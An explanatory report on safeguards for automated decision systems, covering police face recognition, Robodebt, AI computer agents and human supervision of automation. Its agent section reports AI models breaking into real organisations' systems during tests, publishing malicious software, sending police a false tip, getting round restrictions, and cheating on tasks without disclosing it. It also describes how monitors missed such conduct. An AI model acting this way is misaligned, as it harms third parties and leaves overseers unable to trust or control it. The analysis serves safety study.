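Many police forces tell officers that a face match is only a lead, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests this instruction does little by itself. When the British test results came out, an official summary, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, expressed confidence that existing training and procedures protected the public, and said police had reissued their guidance. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators still didn't know a match was intelligence and not evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) says that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action.

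A requirement enforced by someone outside the investigation seems more promising. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can no longer seek an arrest warrant using only a face match and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law. In Kentucky on 6 November 2026, a federal judge allowed Osorio to sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. If other courts agree with the judge, officers will have a personal reason to look for an alibi before making an arrest.

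Detroit offers the closest before-and-after comparison. It had three known wrongful arrests between July 2019 and February 2023, and the ACLU lists none there since. Searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That drop alone should prevent most errors, even if the evidence rule does nothing for the remaining searches, so the two effects can't be separated. With only three earlier arrests, about three years without another could also be partly luck. The new rules probably helped, but Detroit's record doesn't show how much, or how many crimes went unsolved as a result.

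### Notice and appeal

The accused can't challenge a face match they don't know about. Telling the court about the match also matters. The Kentucky judge saw "good reason" to think that Osorio's warrant would have been refused if the detective had explained how he identified him.

Notice is most useful when it includes the evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares legal and administrative challenges by how much evidence the challengers could see. Challengers got full access and a remedy in Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas home-care case, while those who challenged Indiana's automated welfare system got no access and lost. This pattern suggests that access helps, but it may not explain the remedies, because a court or royal commission that can force disclosure can usually force a remedy too. California also reversed mass lockouts of benefit claimants without giving them access to the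 evidence.

Appeals failed to stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision cancelled or changed one person's debt but left income averaging in place for everyone else. An agency that loses an appeal over a rule used in many cases should have to suspend the rule and recheck every case decided under it. Software makes this easier because the agency can search for all the affected cases at once.

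### Impact assessments

An impact assessment sets out whom a system could harm and how the agency using it will prevent that, usually before the system is used. The EU's AI Act will require one from many public bodies that use high-risk systems, once those rules take effect. Under a related New York City requirement, police must publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology. The NYPD's current policy *Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the technology as a valuable tool when officers combine it with human analysis and further investigation.

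The city's police watchdog reported on 17 November 2026 that the force largely complies with the law but has gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The force's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face searches in 2025, around a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Patch. Supervisors can still miss errors because of automation bias. But when a force publishes a safeguard and then skips it, its documents describe a safer system than the one in use, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

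An assessment would be more useful if it committed the agency to reporting figures that outsiders could check, such as the share of searches reviewed and the number of arrests later found to be wrong. Such figures are scarce, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems.

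### Withdrawing the system

Withdrawal is the only one of these safeguards certain to stop a system's errors, but it often comes late and doesn't undo the harm. In 2020 the Australian government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on income averaging (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). By then, some people had spent years paying or disputing debts they didn't owe.

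Withdrawing one system may also leave similar ones running. In 2020, a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a welfare-fraud detection system, because it violated the right to privacy. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the ruling had limited immediate effects because it depended on the circumstances of that case and settled little about automated fraud detection in general.

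### Repairing these systems or banning some uses

More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition. Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate. This is the best argument for a ban because it would still apply however much the technology improved. A perfect system would end false matches but would also let police identify everyone at a protest. There is also a practical reason for a ban, since officers have repeatedly ignored existing policies, and safeguards that depend on officers give little protection if officers keep skipping them.

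In a response to a British government consultation, Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University in London, argues that bans take an effective tool from the police and prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to design good safeguards. He cites more than 900 arrests of wanted people in one year through live face recognition, which scans passers-by, and two independent audits of its fairness. Witnesses and detectives also misidentify people without software, so misidentifications would continue under a ban.

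Gikay's point about evidence would be stronger if police routinely counted errors and published what they learned. British forces have searched custody photos with face recognition since 2014, but the regulator did not hear about the bias until late 2025.

A law can also ban some uses of face recognition and permit others. The EU's AI Act forbids building face databases by scraping images from the internet, and allows police to scan crowds live only for certain serious purposes. Searching custody photos for a burglar threatens protesters much less than live scanning does. It seems reasonable to allow such searches where courts enforce a requirement for independent evidence and the police disclose each match, and to suspend them in forces that can't show they comply. American regulators did something similar when they barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance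 for five years, after it had confronted innocent shoppers because of false matches.

A ban on demanding money without evidence of what the person earned in the relevant fortnights would have prevented most of Robodebt's harm. The government could still have compared tax records with benefit claims.

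## AI agents that act on computers

A ban on unsupported demands can work for a benefits agency because officials know in advance that the software will calculate a debt and send a bill. An AI agent can do almost anything on a computer that its user could, including deleting files, changing security settings, sending messages and spending money.

Instructions in ordinary language also leave most of what the user wants unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space probably wants it to empty the recycle bin and remove old installers. They won't think to tell it to keep the only copy of their tax records, because a human helper would take that for granted. Jones and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such limit, and that having to try would defeat the purpose of using ordinary language.

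Agents can take so many kinds of action that no single figure measures how much they have put at risk, which makes it hard to set the kind of limit that trading firms use. Some of these actions are also permanent, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup.

### Searching for harmless instructions that lead to harm

Jones and colleagues built a program to search for unintended behaviour, which they define narrowly enough to exclude misclicks. They began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a public collection of computer tasks for testing agents. A language model proposed harms that could plausibly happen during each task, then reworded the instruction slightly to make those harms more likely, for example by leaving out a safety requirement. Three other models scored the new wordings and rejected any that no real user would write, that had no safe interpretation or that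 openly asked for the harm. This produced 361 variations as starting points for the search.

An agent then carried out each instruction. One model described the agent's actions from screenshots, and another judged whether those actions had caused harm and how severe it was. If the actions had caused no harm, the program used that feedback to reword the instruction and try again, up to ten times.

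| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks using several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (random sample of 120 variations) | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus (most severe cases only) | 80.0% | 70.0% |

Each percentage is the share of starting variations from which the program eventually elicited harm. For Haiku, about a tenth of the variations led to harm that the judging model rated as high or critical in severity. Three researchers checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with 79.5% of the "harmful" ones and 98% of the "harmless" ones. Adjusting Haiku's 72.5% for these errors gives roughly 58%.

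These figures come from an automated search, so they don't measure how often the agents fail in ordinary use. At least two-thirds of the successes required further rewording after the starting variation. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues also counted only tasks on which the agent had done no harm in five runs with the original wording.

That filter allows a rough estimate of the ordinary rate of harm. Haiku's results cover 58 of the 66 tasks, apparently because it did harm at least once on each of the other eight. That would make 8 to 40 of its 330 runs with the original wording harmful, or 2% to 12%. This estimate relies on the automatic judge and on tasks that the researchers picked by hand, so it may be well above the rate for everyday requests.

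More than one model has these weaknesses. Jones and colleagues ran 117 of the successful instructions, all checked by people, three times each on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the instructions led to harm at least once. For instance, agents often deleted too much when given vague requests to clean something up.

Results for newer models are mixed. In the most severe cases, the automatic judge found harm from Claude 4.6 Opus less often than from Claude 4.5 Opus, whose figures were 93% and 90%. All of these agents are well behind the best ones available in December 2026.

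### Real systems entered during tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Each exercise asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The testers told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had left the connection open.

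Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. In its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

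Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January. By then the company had searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other activity. The search found no other incidents as severe. It did find the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked.

| Date of report | Setting | What happened |
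|---|---|---|
| 30 July and 9 September | Cybersecurity tests connected to the internet by mistake | Four Claude models broke into real systems |
| 4 August | Cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access on purpose | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs |
| 9 October | Automated test on randomly chosen web pages | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip |
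| 9 October | Other tests and internal use | Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies |
| 9 October | An Anthropic researcher's statistics project | Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee |

The British figures come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Of the events in the table, only the statistics project was clearly ordinary work, and it took place inside Anthropic. The company searched its own tests, training and internal use, so its reports are weak evidence of how often customers' agents behave this way. The cybersecurity tests also ran without some of the safeguards in released products.

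Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right for break-ins on that scale but is less reassuring about the October cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says those had "minimal real-world impact" and rates them as much less severe than the break-ins. But most of them involved what the company calls "persistence", in which the model couldn't finish a fairly ordinary task as instructed and got round a restriction instead of stopping.

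The false tip had a different cause. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on web pages when it came to a police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

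### Permissions, confirmation and undo

The least-privilege principle is to give an agent only the access its task requires. If Haiku had been able to read web pages but not submit forms, it could not have sent the tip. The computer enforces this limit, so it holds even when the agent misreads its instructions. Someone has to set the permissions for each kind of task, though, and permissions that are too tight block legitimate work. After a few blocked tasks, users may give the agent full access.

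Some tasks also need dangerous permissions. The agent described earlier, which turned on password login for a whole server, needed permission to change login settings because its task was to restrict one account. Before making a change like that, an agent can show the user exactly what it will change and wait for approval. But each request takes the user's time, and people who get too many will start approving them without reading them.

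Asking is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs. If p is the chance that a step is harmful, c the chance that the user notices, L the loss and t the cost of the user's time, the agent should ask when

p × c × L > t

In an invented example, one deletion in 10,000 is harmful, the average loss is $20,000, and users who are asked to confirm each deletion notice half of the harmful ones. Each request then saves $1 on average, while the 15 seconds it takes a worker paid $60 an hour cost 25 cents. If a good backup reduced the average loss to $200, each request would save only one cent, less than the worker's time costs. Users should therefore keep confirmation mainly for steps that no backup can reverse, such as payments, messages and publication.

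Someone must also decide which steps need approval. If the agent decides, it may misjudge a step for the same reason it misread the instruction. A fixed list avoids that problem but can have gaps, as the instructions to Haiku did. It is safer to require approval for anything that sends information out of the computer, then exempt particular actions that have proved harmless.

Backups take up storage, and restoring one erases any good work done since it was made. They also have to be kept where the agent can't delete them. Undoing an agent's action doesn't reverse what other people have already done in response. Removing the malicious software from the repository after an hour did not remove it from the 15 systems that had already installed it.

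Keeping an agent off live systems, by having it work on copies or in a closed network, prevents this kind of harm. However, it makes tests less realistic, and in ordinary work a person has to review the results and transfer them. In the four break-ins, nobody had confirmed that the models were actually cut off from the internet. An engineer could have checked by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine before each series of runs. Telling the models that they were cut off probably made matters worse, because it gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

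A separate program can also check each action before it runs. When Anthropic tested such programs on the first three incidents, the one in its coding product would have blocked two. Another type of monitor checks a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Like an aircraft monitor, it needed a source of information separate from the system it was checking.

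Written prohibitions are the easiest safeguard to add. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested them on 22 models with 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before.

Training can make a model less inclined to do harm, even in situations that nobody listed in advance. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement, but it found no single cause of the original behaviour. A 30% rate is still far too high for training to be the only safeguard.

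### Comparing how often agents cheat

Most deployers can't retrain a model, but they can choose which one to use. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes, as an example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

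| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

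Each score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%. Deployers should take the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% seriously, because it is too large for one scenario to explain.

The rate counts every instance of cheating equally, whether it wastes five minutes or destroys a team's work. Gray Swan sensibly keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check. The score also can't account for a particular company's permissions and backups, and a model with a low score may do worse on other tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier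 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a warning that such cheating is a bad sign for settings where more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic that gives this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That makes a high cheating score worrying, but it doesn't establish how much damage a given score predicts.

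### Will more capable models stop doing this?

Some of this behaviour may occur because agents misunderstand their limits, which should become rarer as models improve. In other cases, agents may understand a limit and cross it anyway to finish the task. Greater ability could make this worse by giving them more ways round the limit.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a mismatch between a model's conduct and what its developer wants, since the testers had given the models false information. In September, it withdrew that judgement and blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning, which favoured whatever interpretation of the evidence let them continue.

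Its strongest evidence comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to read these outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during the exercise. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the real internet but did not use that ability properly while pursuing the task. When researchers edited the record to make the real internet more obvious, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack far less often once researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

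Researchers could use the same method to help classify other failures, by adding the missing fact or limit and running the task again. If the agent stops doing harm, the problem was probably a misunderstanding, and a clearer instruction or a more capable model may be enough. If it continues, better understanding won't help much. Kouremetis's results suggest that both problems are common, since explicit prohibitions stopped most but not all of the cheating.

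Anthropic's newer models have done much better on some tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's test results, reports that the failure rate on one test fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for the later Mythos Preview. In a harder test, where researchers supplied the first part of the model's output, the rate of destructive behaviour fell from 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18–25% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic nevertheless said in a risk report that it had seen Mythos Preview willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, though it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own.

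Progress has not been steady either. Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.7 but responded less to evidence that it should stop, and Anthropic describes it as an outlier for its poor results on tests of these behaviours. Most likely, simple misreadings will become rarer as models improve, while respect for limits will depend on whether developers train and test for it specifically. Deployers can already limit both problems by restricting permissions, because an agent without permission to delete a file can't delete it through misunderstanding or recklessness. The security company Sophos recommends fixed technical controls wherever possible, with a model's trained restraint as an extra layer.

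A lower rate of harm may not mean fewer incidents. If agents cause harm a tenth as often per task but carry out 20 times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles. Anthropic found through monitoring that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses, which could still mean up to 1,000 cases in every ten million.

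## Using human supervision as a safeguard

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person at the last step. A user confirms an agent's payment, a doctor checks a draft note, and a detective compares two photos. The protection this gives depends on what the person is asked to do and whether they are able to do it.

### Approving, watching and answering

A person may approve each action before it happens, as a doctor does when signing a note that an AI scribe drafted. A person may instead watch while the system acts and intervene if something goes wrong, as a driver does with a driver-assistance feature. Or the system may act alone and refer uncertain situations to a person, as Waymo's cars do.

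| What the person needs | Approving each action | Watching and intervening | Answering when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to examine each case | Enough between noticing a problem and the harm, often seconds | As long as the system can safely wait |
| Information | The proposed action, and evidence from outside the system | A direct view of the surroundings and of what the system is doing | Whatever the system's question leaves out |
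| Attention | Sustained through long runs of correct cases | Continuous, with almost nothing to do | Brief but immediate |
| Skill | Judging the case without the system's answer | Taking over at the most difficult moment | Understanding a situation they did not see develop |
| Authority | Refusing without being penalised for delay | Stopping the system at once | Saying "I don't know" and keeping the system waiting |

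Requiring a person to approve each action looks safest on paper because nothing happens without consent, but it is slow and repetitive. Having a person watch the system lets it work at full speed but leaves that person the least time to react. Having a person answer the system's questions takes the least staff time, but it works only if the system can detect that it is in trouble. The person never hears about errors the system misses, and can also give a wrong answer, as Waymo's remote worker did about the school bus in Austin.

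### Two crashes with hands-free driving

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed on mapped freeways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes eight days apart in early 2024. In each, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. Three people in the stationary cars died.

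In San Antonio, Texas, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit freeway. The driver of an approaching Ford had a clear view of it for about 12 seconds, but he was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze, and the system alerted him whenever he looked away from the road for five straight seconds. It alerted him twice in the half-minute before the crash, the second time eight seconds before impact.

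A glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the timer. In the final five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classed him as attentive throughout, although he looked at the road for only one second in total.

The Philadelphia driver was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was around twice the legal limit. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her holding an object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel, and the system recorded her as looking at the windshield. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car. When he stared at a phone held there, the system classed him as looking at the road.

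The drivers were supposed to watch for stopped vehicles, which the car handled badly. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, because false detections could make it brake for no reason. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was also unlikely to recognise a stationary car at that speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the main protection against hitting one, after many miles without having to intervene.

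The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It recommended that Ford and NHTSA make driver-monitoring systems add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to minimise looking away. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on while BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding. It further recommended federal design guidelines, recording of data about the automation, and automatic crash notifications to manufacturers. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford promised "serious consideration".

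Stricter monitoring already exists. NTSB compares Ford's system with the requirements for a top rating from Euro NCAP, a European car-safety programme:

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
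| Phone use | Not detected | Must be detected in specified positions |

None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset the European count. The car's gaze recorder did not capture where he looked just before the final five seconds, so it is unclear whether an alert would have come in time. An alert would have helped a drunk driver less, and the NTSB repeated an earlier call for cars that can detect alcohol impairment.

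The crashes are mainly useful as evidence about BlueCruise's monitoring, which measured where drivers' eyes pointed and treated that as attention. They do not show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with it (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). At the average American rate, that distance would involve about 11 deaths. But freeways are safer than most roads, and Ford may not know of every crash, since it learned of the one in San Antonio from an online forum.

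### Doctors who follow wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag. The BlueCruise drivers missed a hazard that the system did not flag, whereas experiments with doctors have mostly tested whether they follow wrong advice.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

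| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the figures do not predict how radiologists would perform with a real product. They might be more careful with real patients, or less careful with a tool that is nearly always right.

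*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

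That average includes the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors made no difference there, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. However, every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the comparison does not show how the misled doctors would have done without it. Part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a more worrying result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below its baseline when the AI gave wrong advice.

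Wrong advice can mislead doctors whether it comes from a person or an AI system. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. An AI system's mistakes can affect far more doctors than a colleague's, because hundreds of hospitals can use the same system at once.

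### Loss of skill

Supervisors who seldom do a task themselves may lose the ability to notice when an AI system does it badly. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use AI to highlight possible growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

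A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no loss of skill. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After it was removed, they did about as well as they had before it was introduced, after adjustment for differences between patients.

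The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Each doctor had used AI for only 69 to 312 procedures, which may be too few for a skill to fade. Neither study covers doctors who learn with AI from the start and never acquire the skill. Hospitals could schedule some procedures without AI to keep doctors in practice, but if the AI helps, patients in those procedures get a less thorough examination.

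### When review adds errors

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of its errors but wrongly overturn 2% of its correct outputs. They leave 40 of the 100 original errors and introduce 198 new ones among the 9,900 correct outputs. The total is 238 errors, more than twice as many as with no review.

If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and f the share of correct outputs that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only when

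e × c > (1 − e) × f

This is the same as e > f / (c + f). For these reviewers the threshold is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. If the system erred in 10% of 10,000 cases, they would reduce the number of errors from 1,000 to 580. If it erred in 1%, they would introduce more errors than they corrected. Review can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewers work as before.

There is some evidence that people reject or ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and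 colleagues, doctors working with AI did better than doctors without it, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone. These trials leave out much of what a doctor contributes, because in written cases someone has already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. The 60 corrections in the example outweigh the 198 new errors if missing an error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as overturning a correct output. That may well be true when the choice is between missing a cancer and ordering an unnecessary scan, but it is much less likely when reviewers can wrongly accuse someone of fraud.

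Better-organised human review can also change the result. The last two rows of the table rest on the invented assumptions that a second reviewer judges 90% of the disputed cases correctly and that the 1,000 cases the system marks as uncertain contain 70 of its 100 errors.

| Arrangement | System's errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of every case | 40 | 198 | 238 |
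| Review of every case, with a second reviewer for disagreements | 46 | 20 | 66 |
| Review of only the 1,000 uncertain cases | 58 | 19 | 77 |

The second reviewer would see only 258 cases, so this improvement would add little work. They should judge each case before learning the first reviewer's decision, or they may simply agree with it. Reviewing only the cases where the system is uncertain takes a tenth of the work, but it misses every error the system makes with confidence.

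### Reasons to keep a person involved

Accountability, which error rates don't measure, is a strong reason for human supervision wherever a system makes decisions about individuals, as in benefits and policing. But this holds only if the official in charge has the time and authority to disagree with the system. Otherwise the official is mainly someone to blame. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB held the driver responsible for drinking and misusing the system, but also listed Ford's poor integration of speed control as a contributing factor.

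People can also handle situations that nobody planned for. In both BlueCruise crashes, a driver ahead had just swerved around the stopped car that the Ford then hit, although in Philadelphia the swerving driver then lost control and struck the barriers. Those drivers were apparently driving manually, while the Ford drivers were waiting for a rare failure. People's ability to handle unusual cases is therefore a better reason to give them those cases directly than to have them watch thousands of routine ones.

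Defenders of human supervision add that the public is more willing to trust a system with a person in charge. That trust benefits the public only if the person catches errors. A hospital or agency could earn that trust by publishing how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they overturn.

### What improves supervision

Human supervision seems to work better when people are shown how reliable each output is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

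The ratings came from three other language models, so the warning did not depend on ChatGPT judging itself. But the researchers had written the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than ones they would make themselves. If all the models shared a mistaken belief, the light would still be green. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure.

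Explanations of AI recommendations are a less dependable safeguard. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. It also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Deciding first takes extra time on every case, so it suits a biopsy result better than a routine note.

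Rare errors are especially hard to notice. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly watched road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. In an earlier study, half of the scenes contained a hazard, and people reached 80% accuracy with less than half a second of video.

An employer can make errors less rare by mixing known ones into the reviewers' work, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of bags. Those experiments did not test this remedy, so its effect on reviewers of AI output is uncertain. It does let the employer measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which is otherwise hard to do. If they caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also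 overturn more correct outputs, so the employer has to count those mistakes as well as the errors caught. Somebody must also remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them. The method is unsuitable for people supervising automated driving on a freeway, because placing a stopped car in the road would be dangerous.

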